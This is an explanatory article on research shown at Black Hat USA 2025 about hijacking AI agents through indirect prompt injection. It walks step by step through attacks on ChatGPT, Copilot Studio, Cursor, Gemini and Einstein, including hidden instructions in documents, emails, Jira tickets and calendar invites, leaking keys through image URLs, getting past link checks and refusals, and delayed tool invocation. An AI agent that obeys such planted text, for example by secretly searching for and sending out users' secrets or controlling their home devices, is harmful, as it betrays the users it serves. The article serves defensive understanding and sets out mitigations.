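# Black Hat USA 2025 and the attacks on AI agents

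## The conference and the weakness in AI agents

Black Hat is a series of computer security conferences that began in 1997. At its yearly Las Vegas event, Black Hat USA, researchers show how they broke into widely used products. At the August 2025 event, several teams showed that an outsider could take control of AI agents, which are language models that can call tools to act on other systems, such as by searching files, sending email or changing a database. Their targets included ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini, Salesforce Einstein and the code editor Cursor. The outsider only had to leave text where the agent would later read it, and did not need the victim's password.

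The 2025 event ran from August 2 to August 7 at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. Black Hat (2025) set aside the first four days for training courses and the last two for the Briefings, the research talks that its review board selects. The AI Summit on August 5 was a separate one-day programme on AI in cybersecurity, with its own pass. Afterwards Black Hat reported 20,000 verified attendees, more than 100 Briefings and more than 425 vendors in the exhibition hall. Outside counts of the Briefings differ a little. Brook (2025), in *10 Black Hat talks we want to see in 2025*, found 118 sessions on the schedule before the event. In *Hacker Summer Camp 2026*, a study of three security conferences, the code-scanning company Semgrep (2026) puts the number at 110, of which Black Hat filmed 101.

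### How much of the programme concerned agents

The attacks on agents drew a lot of attention, but the programme only modestly supports the idea that the whole conference had turned to them.

Conference Intel's *Black Hat USA 2025*, an unofficial and machine-written list, has one-line summaries of 93 recorded sessions, keynotes included. Suppose a talk counts only if it is mainly about attacking language models that use tools or read a user's data, or about defending them from such attacks. Five talks then qualify:

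- the security firm Zenity on assistants used in companies, the source of the attacks it named AgentFlayer
- researchers from SafeBreach and the Technion on hijacking Gemini through calendar invitations
- NVIDIA on exploiting and securing agents
- David Brockler of NCC Group on designing agent systems to be safe
- Kudelski Security on flaws in AI tools for developers

A talk from Tencent is a borderline case because it covered short strings of text that force a model to output exactly what an attacker wants, which is an attack on the model more than on an agent. The list is missing about twenty Briefings, so five is a minimum. That is a little under 5% of Semgrep's total of 110. At least ten other sessions on the list used language models as a tool, for example to find software flaws, write malware or sift logs, so using AI was a more common subject than attacking it.

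The evidence for 2024 is thinner. tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* collects the abstracts, and only one Briefing there comes close to passing the same test, a talk by NVIDIA's Rich Harang on securing applications built on language models. The collection omits at least one talk that would clearly pass, Zenity's on Microsoft Copilot. The count rises from two to five, but both lists are incomplete, so they can't support a precise growth rate.

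The larger jump seems to have come a year later. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, written for the security firm Straiker, Rousseau (2026) counted 35 relevant talks among 121 Briefings, or nearly 29%. That category is much wider than the one above because it includes talks about using AI to attack ordinary software. Rousseau lists ten talks on attacks against agents, which is the fairer number to compare with the five in 2025. Semgrep also found that the share of talks on AI rose by ten percentage points across the three conferences between 2025 and 2026.

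*Black Hat 2025* (2025), a report by analysts at the research firm Forrester, describes agent-themed marketing at virtually every booth in the exhibition hall. Most of it advertised defensive products. At least half a dozen vendors claimed to have the first AI-powered security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for intrusions. But the analysts thought vendors had barely begun to consider how to secure what agents themselves set out to do. One vendor had a classifier for an agent's intent, but it could not yet distinguish benign intent from malicious intent.

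### How an agent works and how an outsider takes it over

A plain chatbot receives a question and returns text, whereas an agent runs in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It then produces a tool call, which is a request to run a function, such as one that searches a mailbox. Ordinary software around the model runs that function and adds the result to the text the model has received so far. The model processes all of that text again and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

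*From Prompts to Pwns*, the slides of NVIDIA's talk (Lynch and Harang, 2025), gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the day's stock-market trends and save the summary as a spreadsheet. The agent takes a screenshot to find the web browser, moves the mouse to the address bar, types an address, takes another screenshot, saves the figures and opens the file to check it. Each action depends on what the previous one returned, and nobody wrote the sequence beforehand.

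Much of the returned text comes from other people. A connector lets an assistant read from or act in an outside service such as Google Drive, and it can bring in documents that colleagues or strangers may have written. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside data and tools, lets them bring in such text from many more services.

All this text reaches the model in one stream. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, then perhaps the body of a stranger's email. Markers may show where each part begins, but the model has no separate channel for commands, and nothing forces it to treat the email purely as material to summarise. If the email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the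 assistant.

Lynch and Harang's simplest case is a shop whose assistant looks up answers in a product catalogue. An attacker plants an instruction in a product's entry. When a customer later asks about that product, the assistant retrieves the entry and gives a seemingly helpful answer with a link to the attacker's website.

SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* likened the weakness in AI agents to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless site runs them. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model takes in both as text, and its usefulness depends on responding flexibly to whatever that text contains.

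Injection alone does not amount to a theft. A serious attack on an agent needs three things:

1. **A way in:** somewhere the attacker can put text that the agent will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a support ticket or a web page.
2. **Access to something valuable:** the user's files, a customer database, passwords stored on a developer's machine.
3. **A way out or a harmful action:** a means of exfiltration, which is moving the stolen data to the attacker, or a tool that does damage directly, for instance by changing records.

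If an assistant reads strangers' email but holds no private data and has no tools, the worst it can do is mislead its user. That can still be harmful, but it is a smaller problem. Designers most easily overlook the third item, a way to send data out, because it need not look like a tool. According to the abstract of Zenity's Black Hat talk, *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), displaying an image is enough to get data out. The model writes the stolen data into the image's web address, and the chat window sends that address to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image.

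### Forerunners and the meaning of zero-click

Zenity had attacked this kind of assistant at Black Hat a year earlier. Its 2024 talk was about Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email and documents. TechTarget reported that code hidden in an email could feed malicious prompts to the victim's Copilot, which then gave false answers and could help harvest the victim's login details. In 2025 Zenity's speakers wrote in *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about their new talk, that the 2024 attacks still worked.

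The other forerunner was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, two months before the conference. Microsoft had already repaired it. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a related work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents, and the instructions made it put internal data into the address of an image. Aim Security called the attack zero-click because the victim did not have to open the email or click a link.

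Researchers disagree about whether EchoLeak was a zero-click attack. In older usage, the term described attacks, such as those on phones, in which a message arrives and compromises the device without the owner doing anything. EchoLeak required the victim to ask Copilot something, so it counts as zero-click only if ordinary use of the assistant does not count as a click.

Zenity's abstract promised attacks that "work with no user interaction", but *Pwn the Enterprise* uses a different definition. A one-click attack needs one ill-advised action from the victim, such as following a link, while a zero-click attack leaves the victim with nothing tangible to do in self-defence. The speakers therefore gave the zero-click label to an attack that begins only when a salesperson asks Einstein about open customer cases. Their Gemini attacks also begin with a routine question, but they called these one-click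 because the user must then act on the hijacked assistant's bad advice. The labels depend only on whether the victim makes a mistake, so a zero-click attack can still require the victim to use the assistant.

This looser sense is defensible because summarising email is what the product is for, and no security training could sensibly tell people to stop. But it covers two different risks. Some company agents process incoming email automatically, so an attacker can trigger them at any time. Other attacks work only if the user asks a particular question, which may take a long time or never happen.

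### Autonomy and NVIDIA's design advice

Becca Lynch and Rich Harang work on NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Their talk opened the Briefings on August 6 and is the most useful 2025 presentation for understanding why agents are harder to protect than chatbots.

Lynch and Harang sort applications by how many paths the data can take. At level 0, the user sends a prompt and the model answers. A level 1 system makes a fixed chain of calls, so its designer knows the entire flow of data in advance. Level 2 adds branches. The designer can still trace every possible route, but the input determines which one the system takes. Level 3 systems have loops, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The stock-market agent above is at level 3.

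Security depends on where hostile text can travel. In a fixed chain, an engineer can mark the step that reads a web page and make sure that no later step has dangerous powers. In a loop, text from that page may influence any later action, including which tool the agent calls next. One slide shows an agent failing to install a software library because of an error in the name, then correcting the name and trying again without human involvement. A designer who had checked only the original instruction would not have foreseen the second attempt.

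NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes one of the demonstrations in more detail. The researchers created a mock software project in a public repository, where anyone could report a problem or propose a change. They first posted a false problem report containing a command that would fetch and run a hostile program. A demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent, which came with a warning to run it only in isolation, carried out the command when asked to help with open problems, giving the researchers control of the machine. Cursor flagged the risk to the user and declined to run the command.

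They then hid the hostile code in a software package that a proposed change would add to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review the open proposals, it installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the code. The attack assumed that the user had switched on auto-run, the setting that lets Cursor execute commands without asking. Even so, it exposes a weakness in screening text for dangerous commands. Cursor's check worked on the problem report, where the command was visible, but did not stop the package, which ran the hostile code only when installed.

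Developers should therefore assume that prompt injection will succeed and design the rest of the system accordingly. Lynch and Harang add two rules. The first is that an attacker can use anything the model can see, so untrusted text and sensitive data should stay apart for as long as possible. The second is that once untrusted text has influenced an output, that output and everything derived from it remain untrusted.

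NVIDIA recommends giving an agent as little autonomy as the job allows, preferably a predefined workflow. Where that is too restrictive, a person should approve sensitive actions. An agent that must run unsupervised should run in a separate virtual machine with limited access to the network and to company data. A container on the developer's own computer also helps, but it isolates the agent less. To close the image route, the slides advise removing links from the model's output and restricting where the chat window can load images from.

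Human approval is probably the weakest of these measures. In another Cursor demonstration, Lynch and Harang used invisible characters to hide instructions in a project's rules file. The instructions told the agent to find an excuse for the user to approve a command, so the user would be relying on an explanation that the attacker had shaped. Isolation limits the damage whatever the user believes, but it also removes some of the access that makes an agent useful.

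Much of the remaining advice predates language models, such as giving each component the fewest permissions it needs, checking what goes in and out, and planning for a breach. Lynch and Harang argued that most "AI" vulnerabilities do harm only in combination with ordinary ones. Kudelski Security's talk at the same conference supports their argument. According to Conference Intel, Kudelski's team audited more than a dozen AI-powered developer tools with conventional methods and found vulnerabilities in every one.

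## Stealing data through ChatGPT, Copilot Studio and Cursor

Zenity sells software for monitoring and controlling AI agents. On August 6, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, and its threat researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the AgentFlayer attacks on six products: ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor, Salesforce Einstein, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In that day's press release, Zenity (2025) called them "working exploits with immediate, real-world consequences" and recommended its own platform as protection. The company had a commercial reason to make the attacks sound severe, and some of the claims in the press release are stronger than those in the technical posts from its research arm, Zenity Labs.

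Those posts describe the attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio and Cursor in enough detail to follow them from start to finish.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot Studio | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A document with invisible text | An email to a customer-service inbox | A support request that becomes a developer's task |
| Trigger | The user has ChatGPT process the document | The email arrives | The developer asks Cursor for help with the task |
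| Data reached | Keys stored in Google Drive | An internal file and customer records | A login token and dummy cloud credentials |
| Way out | The web address of an image | An email to the attacker | A comment on the task, or a web request |
| Defence that failed | A link check that trusted the image's host | Filters on the agent's input and output | The model's refusal to look for secrets |

### ChatGPT and the image address

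Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on ChatGPT describes an attack that starts with a document containing instructions in tiny white type. The file looks ordinary to a reader, but ChatGPT receives the hidden text too. The attacker can send the file to someone who is likely to upload it, or share it through Google Drive. Sharing it this way requires only the victim's email address, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. A malicious employee could also add hidden text to many of the company's existing documents.

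The theft then takes five steps:

1. The victim uploads the document and asks ChatGPT to summarise it.
2. The hidden text instructs ChatGPT to skip the summary and search the victim's Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that let one program use another's services.
3. ChatGPT finds the keys and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The victim's browser tries to load the image and so sends the whole address, keys included, to the server that hosts it.
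5. The attacker reads the keys in that server's log.

ChatGPT tends to refuse requests for keys, so Sharbat put the instructions in a story about a developer with a deadline. Sharbat also instructed ChatGPT not to mention the search.

The user still had to get ChatGPT to process the document, so the attack is zero-click only in Zenity's looser sense. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a version in which the file is already in the victim's Drive and a question about a recent meeting triggers the attack. That version would be harder to avoid because the victim doesn't have to choose the file, but Zenity's step-by-step account covers only the case where the user uploads the file.

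Sharbat's first attempt failed at the fourth step. OpenAI already knew that images could leak data, and ChatGPT sent each image's address to a checking service called url_safe before displaying the image. The service rejected the unfamiliar server Sharbat had chosen. Sharbat then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service, and ChatGPT displayed it.

The check failed because it accepted addresses based on their host. Anyone can rent space on Azure and log every request for a file, including any extra text at the end of the address, so an attacker could read that text even though Microsoft ran the server. On the blog that also carries *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury wrote in July 2025 that url_safe was supposed to block any image address that ChatGPT had composed itself. An address containing newly found keys fits that description, so the check should have blocked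 it regardless of its host.

Other researchers had found this weakness first. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the image problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI introduced url_safe that December. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows Rehberger using the same Azure service to steal a user's chat history, and says OpenAI had received a report of the bypass in October 2024. Tenable (2025), another security company, found that url_safe always accepted addresses at bing.com, which could redirect the browser to a site the attacker chose. Rehberger's attack took what was already in ChatGPT's context. Zenity's main addition was the connector, which its attack used to make the assistant search the victim's files for something worth stealing.

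OpenAI later changed the check. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if that exact address appears in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address ending in a freshly stolen key would not be in that index. This test is much better, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a narrow gap. An attacker whose website has a separate indexed page for each letter and digit could spell out a secret by making the agent visit those pages in turn. The method is slow, and requests may arrive out of order.

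The Decoder reported that the 2025 attack was also limited to small amounts of data and could not extract whole documents. But an API key is a short string, and a stolen one may give access to much more data. Zenity argued that the method would work against other connected services, such as SharePoint and GitHub, but its post demonstrates the attack only on Google Drive.

The press release also claims that an attacker could "compromise every future session" of a victim's ChatGPT. This attack relies on ChatGPT's memory, the notes it carries from one conversation to the next. In one of Zenity's videos, planted text altered the memory, and ChatGPT later recommended a malicious software library when the victim asked for code. In another, it urged the victim to do something foolish. But Bargury's July post also includes a case in which ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, refused to store a malicious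 memory from a Google Drive document. The technique evidently worked only some of the time, and neither the press release nor *Pwn the Enterprise* gives a success rate.

### Copilot Studio and the "entire CRM"

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built on it. The agent read each incoming request, looked up the customer's previous dealings with the firm and emailed the details to a suitable consultant, all without human involvement.

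Zenity built a simplified copy of McKinsey's agent rather than attacking the original. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on the discovery phase describes the copy, which monitored an inbox that anyone could email and started work whenever a message arrived. It had a file listing each customer's representative, a tool for retrieving records from the company's Salesforce CRM, and a tool for sending email.

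Sharbat attacked the copy by emailing it. One email made the agent reply with the name of its file. Another made it list its tools, including an internal Microsoft search tool that Zenity had not added. With those names, Sharbat could write more precise instructions in the next emails, which made the agent send back the contents of the file and then customer records from Salesforce.

Nobody at the target company had to do anything, so this attack was zero-click even in the strict sense.

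According to SC Media, Sharbat said at the talk that the existing defences had not helped because agents often have filters for input and output, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Once the injected email had passed the input filter, the Salesforce tool would return whatever records the model requested.

Zenity's main advice is to specify which addresses may trigger an agent. That would work for an internal assistant, but a customer-service inbox must accept mail from people the company may not know. Restricting whom the agent can email looks more practical here. The agent only needed to write to the company's own staff, so an email tool that refused all other recipients would have stopped it from emailing data to outsiders without rejecting customers' messages.

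The press release says that an agent "showcased by Microsoft on stage" leaked "entire CRM databases". Zenity tested the copy, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on data exfiltration reports much smaller amounts. The internal file held about 10 rows, and Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows in one message. The email with the Salesforce data contained dozens of records, as many as would fit.

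The post does not give the size of the test database, so those dozens may have been everything in it. A real company's CRM would be far larger, and copying all of it would take many emails, each requesting a different batch. At 100 rows per email, for example, copying 50,000 customer records would take 500 emails. An agent that answers automatically might well comply, but Zenity did not demonstrate a theft on that scale, and the company would be more likely to notice hundreds of odd emails. The test shows that a stranger could extract real fields from a connected CRM by email alone, which is serious even if an attacker could not copy the entire database.

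### How Zenity counted exposed agents

The press release also says that Zenity found over 3,000 of these agents "in the wild" that could reveal their internal tools. *Pwn the Enterprise* puts the number above 3,500 and attributes it to *power pwn*, an open-source tool that can search for Copilot Studio agents accessible without logging in.

Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* explains how to find agents by guessing the web addresses of their demonstration pages. Each address contains a part derived from an identifier that Microsoft's servers disclose for a company's domain name, a short code that software can find by trial and error, and the agent's name, which often consists of predictable words. Zenity generated large numbers of possible addresses and tested them from outside. Microsoft's server responded differently depending on whether an agent was open, required a login or did not exist.

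The figure of 3,000 is a count of possible targets, not of companies whose CRM data an outsider could steal. The scan showed that a stranger could talk to these agents, but not that they held customer data or could send email. Zenity Labs acknowledges that a publicly accessible agent is not necessarily evidence of a vulnerability, and some companies presumably want the public to use theirs. The scan also looked for web chat pages, whereas Sharbat's attack arrived through an inbox.

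Some of the exposure was clearly harmful, though. Zenity used one agent to obtain a Fortune 500 company's confidential document. A later scan found tens of thousands of Copilot Studio agents, but that total includes any that outsiders couldn't use.

One cause was that Copilot Studio used to make new agents available without a login by default, which Microsoft has since changed. The problem has continued since then. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists agents "exposed without authentication" among the mistakes the company repeatedly sees in its customers' systems. Microsoft has no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem in its own product, so this is good evidence for Zenity's general point, though it does not confirm the number.

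### Cursor and the support ticket

Many software companies receive customer requests through a service such as Zendesk and automatically copy them into Jira, where developers track their tasks as tickets. This lets an outsider create a ticket by emailing the support address. Zenity used specialised Google searches to find hundreds of inboxes that open Jira tickets this way.

Cursor can read the tickets if a developer connects it to Jira through MCP. When the developer asks for help with a ticket, Cursor retrieves it along with the stranger's instructions. Zenity's Marina Simakov tested what could happen next and published the results on August 1 in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post about Jira.

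Simakov first tried to steal secrets from the project's own files. When he openly requested API keys in a ticket, Cursor refused, saying that this would go against good security practice. Simakov then rewrote the ticket, replacing any mention of keys with the name of a fruit and identifying them by the characters that such strings usually begin with. Cursor searched the project and found a login token. It could send the token out by posting it in a comment on the ticket, which some companies' systems copy back to the customer, or by including it in a request to a website that the attacker controlled.

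This worked without the developer's approval because auto-run was on. Simakov calls that a common configuration, since approving every tool call is exhausting.

The other test targeted files outside the project. Simakov put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the folder where developers normally keep real ones. Cursor's protection for external files was on but did not stop the agent from reading them. The model itself was harder to trick and rejected several tickets. It eventually complied with one that presented the search as troubleshooting, again used harmless names, and hid the instructions in an encoded block of text.

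Cursor located the credentials and prepared a web request containing them, but did not send it because Simakov had switched auto-run off as a precaution. Simakov writes that the theft would have been automatic with the setting on. That is very likely, given the result on the project files, but the post does not document a completed theft of local credentials.

In *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, notes two limits on the attack. The developer has to direct Cursor to the malicious ticket, and Cursor then follows the instructions "at least some of the time". A partial success rate gives a company only limited protection, since an attacker can easily submit more tickets.

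The attack entered through Jira but relied on Cursor's built-in tools for the rest, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). Snyk, which also sells security products, had a scanner for dangerous combinations of tools, but it checked only the MCP connections that users had added and would have missed this combination. Snyk extended the scanner to cover the built-in tools. A company that reviewed its Jira connection in isolation could also miss the danger.

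Bargury uses Cursor's refusals to illustrate the difference between soft and hard boundaries. A soft boundary depends on a model's judgement, such as training a model to refuse, instructing it to behave or screening its input with a classifier. A hard boundary is ordinary software that makes an action impossible, whatever the model produces. Bargury argues that soft boundaries usually work, but an attacker can keep rephrasing until one attempt succeeds. A hard boundary fails only if the software has a flaw.

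Simakov's tests fit this distinction well. New wording got past the refusals, while the approval step worked when it was on. But hard boundaries can fail too, since the ChatGPT attack got past url_safe, which Bargury counts as one. Nobody can list every sentence that might get past a model's refusals, but OpenAI could identify the faulty rule and replace it.

Bargury concedes that hard boundaries make agents less useful. Vendors under pressure from competitors have removed several of them. Developers who use auto-run make the same trade on a small scale, giving up the approval step to save time.

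### Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Zenity's evidence is thinner for the two remaining products. On Gemini, Google's assistant, the attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing instructions that take effect when the victim asks a routine question. In one video, the victim asks for a supplier's bank details and Gemini gives the attacker's account instead. In another, the victim asks for a summary of their email and Gemini urges them to click on a link to a phishing site, which imitates a trustworthy site to steal login details.

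The harm in both attacks comes when the victim makes a payment or enters a password. Neither attack needs a way to send data out, so a link check like OpenAI's would not prevent the bank fraud. Confirming new account details by telephone would probably prevent it, as long as staff do not treat the assistant's answer as confirmation.

Zenity showed a similar phishing attack involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, starting with an email from outside the company. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* summary page claims much more, including hijacking through Teams messages and shared documents and the theft of past chats, but gives no technical details. According to Bargury's July post, Microsoft Copilot does not display the kind of images used against ChatGPT, so stealing chats would have required another way to send the data out, which the summary page does not identify.

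The Zenity Labs archive has separate posts from August 2025 on ChatGPT, Cursor and Einstein, but none from that summer or early autumn on the Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot attacks. For those two, Zenity published mainly short videos and a few sentences describing each. The videos are reasonable evidence that the attacks worked at least once, but an outsider could not use them to repeat the tests or judge how often the attacks succeed.

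## Delayed instructions in Gemini and Salesforce Einstein

Google and Salesforce had both built hard boundaries against indirect prompt injection. Gemini would not use certain sensitive tools in the same turn in which it read untrusted text. Einstein, Salesforce's CRM assistant, displayed the results of its tool calls without passing them through the model. Researchers got past both defences with delayed tool invocation, in which they planted an instruction that stayed in the conversation and took effect only when the user next said something.

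### Rehberger's original attack

Johann Rehberger discovered the weakness in November 2023, while testing the Google assistant that later became Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* reports that hidden instructions could make the assistant call its Flights, Hotels and YouTube extensions, but not the Workspace extension, which could read the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google blocked sensitive tools whenever untrusted text entered the conversation, but only for that turn (one user message and the assistant's reply).

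Rehberger therefore wrote an email telling the assistant to wait for the user's next request and then fetch a document about cats from the user's Google Drive. The user asked about the email, which brought the instruction into the conversation. At the next request, the assistant called the Workspace extension and printed the document in the chat. The text did not reach the attacker because Google had already stopped the assistant from leaking data through image URLs.

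The delay also makes the tool call look like something the user asked for. When the user sends the second message, the conversation contains both the attacker's condition and a genuine remark from the user that meets it.

Rehberger used the technique again in February 2025 to alter Gemini's long-term memory. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. The summary ended with a planted condition, followed by an offer to tell the user more. When the user accepted, which met the condition, Gemini saved several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. Gemini showed a notice that it had saved something, so an attentive user could have caught the change.

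MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems now lists the technique as *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way around "plan-then-execute" designs, in which an agent settles on its actions before it reads any untrusted data and cannot revise them afterwards. Each plan covers only one request, so the next message starts a new plan, and by then the planted text is part of the conversation.

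### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair built on Rehberger's technique in "Invitation Is All You Need", the Gemini study they presented at Black Hat. They call their attacks promptware, meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware. They tested Gemini's web and mobile applications and Google Assistant, which also ran on Gemini.

In these products, a central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands each part to a specialised agent, such as one for the calendar or one for Google Home, which controls household devices. To contain a hijacked agent, only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each agent keeps its working context private and returns only its output. A malicious calendar entry therefore can't make the calendar agent directly open a window in the user's home.

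The attack works within both rules:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction to open the windows when the user says thanks.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events, and the orchestrator starts the calendar agent.
3. The calendar agent returns the events, and the malicious title enters the orchestrator's context along with the rest.
4. Gemini presents the list and the victim thanks it.
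5. The orchestrator treats the thanks as the signal to act and starts the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

The victim may never see the invite's title. *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* (Witts, 2025), a report from the talk, notes that the instruction was behind the calendar's "show more" button. Almost any English word, not just a word of thanks, could trigger some of the planted instructions, and one started a video call when the user answered "no" to an offer of further help.

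WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out, the boiler came on and the smart shutters over four windows rolled up. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

### What the researchers demonstrated

The study sorts 14 scenarios into five classes by what the planted text can reach. The researchers assigned the ratings in the table themselves.

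| Class | What the attacker gains | Scenarios and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Control of answers in the current conversation | Abusive text (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | False notes that affect later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
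| Automatic agent invocation | A different Gemini agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video through Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a worm (critical) |

Nassi, Cohen and Yair did not demonstrate two of these scenarios. For disinformation through long-term memory, they credit Rehberger's earlier work and include the class for completeness. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a later study from Yair's company, SafeBreach, acknowledges that the 2025 attack failed to get Gemini to save information to its memory or schedule recurring actions. Delayed invocation worked on the other tools, and SafeBreach suspected that Google had put a stricter check on the long-term features.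 Rehberger's demonstration shows that memory poisoning was possible, though apparently not with every version of the technique.

The researchers extrapolated the worm from the email attack. A worm is malware that spreads itself from one victim to the next. This one would collect the addresses of a victim's contacts and send them to the attacker's server, which would email the same malicious text to each contact. The researchers had shown that planted text could send some email data to an outside server, but they did not build the rest. Each new victim would also have to ask Gemini about their email and then give the trigger, which would slow the spread.

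Phishing is a borderline case. The paper's demonstration made Gemini recommend a real Kickstarter project and link to its page, and the researchers argued that a link to a fake login page would work the same way. Changing the link is a small step, and Witts reports that the talk included a malicious link disguised as a GitHub address.

The data thefts worked, but they took less than the scenario names suggest. To steal calendar data, the researchers used two invitations. One made Gemini write the day's event titles into a web address, and the other made it open that address when the user said thanks. The receiving server logged six meeting titles. The email version sent out only a message's subject line. Subject lines can be sensitive, and Witts's example mentions a $50 million funding round, but the critical rating for stealing emails seems to be based on a larger loss.

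The location attack needs a similar qualification, because opening the attacker's website reveals the phone's IP address, which usually gives only an approximate location. The Zoom attack needs less qualification, because the planted text caused the phone to open the app, join the attacker's meeting and stream the victim's video.

### Calendar settings and the half click

The attacker needs the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation onto the calendar. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, a user can set the calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Known senders include the user's contacts, members of the same organisation and anyone the user has dealt with before.

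The two stricter settings would keep a stranger's invitation off the calendar until the user allowed it. They offer less protection against a colleague, a former partner or someone who has already exchanged emails with the victim. Several of the attackers Nassi and colleagues consider are people the victim knows, such as a boss or spouse trying to find out where the victim is.

The researchers considered the attack practical partly because they expected most users to keep the default setting for who can add invitations. But Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed that setting from its default. If Wen is right, keeping the default would protect most users from strangers' invitations. The researchers replied that they had also carried out some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. This is a good answer for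 those attacks, since anyone can send an email, but it doesn't cover all 14.

Once the text is in place, the victim has to ask about their meetings or email. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. It could count as one click because the victim must do something, or as zero clicks because people check their calendars and inboxes several times a day. The label is more informative than Zenity's broad use of "zero-click", but it doesn't reflect that a delayed attack also needs a second message from the victim. If the trigger is a word of thanks, a user who reads the answer and closes the app is safe, at least in that conversation. An instruction triggered by almost any word is much harder to avoid.

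### How the risk scores work

The researchers adapted their scoring method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. It combines a score for how easily someone could carry out an attack with a score for the harm it could do. The first score is the average of six factors, each rated higher when it makes the attack easier. The researchers scored the attack that opens the windows first without their proposed defences and then with them.

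| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of AI processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a science graduate) | 1 (significant expertise in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (unlimited) | 3 (unlimited) |
| Knowledge needed | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
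| User interaction | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
| **Average** | **2.5 (very likely)** | **1.17 (unlikely)** |

The harm score covers safety, privacy, money and the running of the household. Nassi and colleagues rated the effect on safety severe, because a burglar could climb in, and the effect on privacy critical, because someone could photograph the occupants. This made the overall impact critical. An attack with critical impact is a critical risk if it is very likely and a medium risk if it is unlikely.

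"Very likely" here means the attack is easy to attempt. The six factors don't cover how often Gemini follows the planted instruction or whether the victim owns windows that Google Home can open. Few people own such windows, so a random Gemini user is far less likely to suffer this attack than the label suggests. The burglary argument is also weaker for shutters like those in the Tel Aviv flat, because raising a shutter exposes the room but leaves the window closed.

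The second score is even less certain. The whole drop, from 15 points to 7, comes from the researchers' judgement that an attacker would now need months of preparation, special hardware and inside knowledge of the defences. They did not test this by attacking a protected system. The score also applies to the defences they proposed, so it does not measure how well the fixes that Google deployed work.

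The paper says 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its ratings put 10 of the 14 scenarios in that range, or 71%. The 73% may come from an older count. The abstract for *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the same team's talk at DEF CON, another security conference, gives 15 exploits, and 11 of 15 is 73%. Excluding the two undemonstrated scenarios, disinformation and the worm, would change the share only slightly, to 9 of 12, or 75%. The figure does depend on the likelihood scores, which are in the top band for almost every scenario.

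### Which proposed defences address the delay

Nassi and colleagues scored five defences as a package, but they differ a lot in how well they fit a delayed attack.

- **Context isolation** would keep each agent's context private and let it share only its output. Gemini already worked this way, and the malicious title reached the orchestrator as part of the output.
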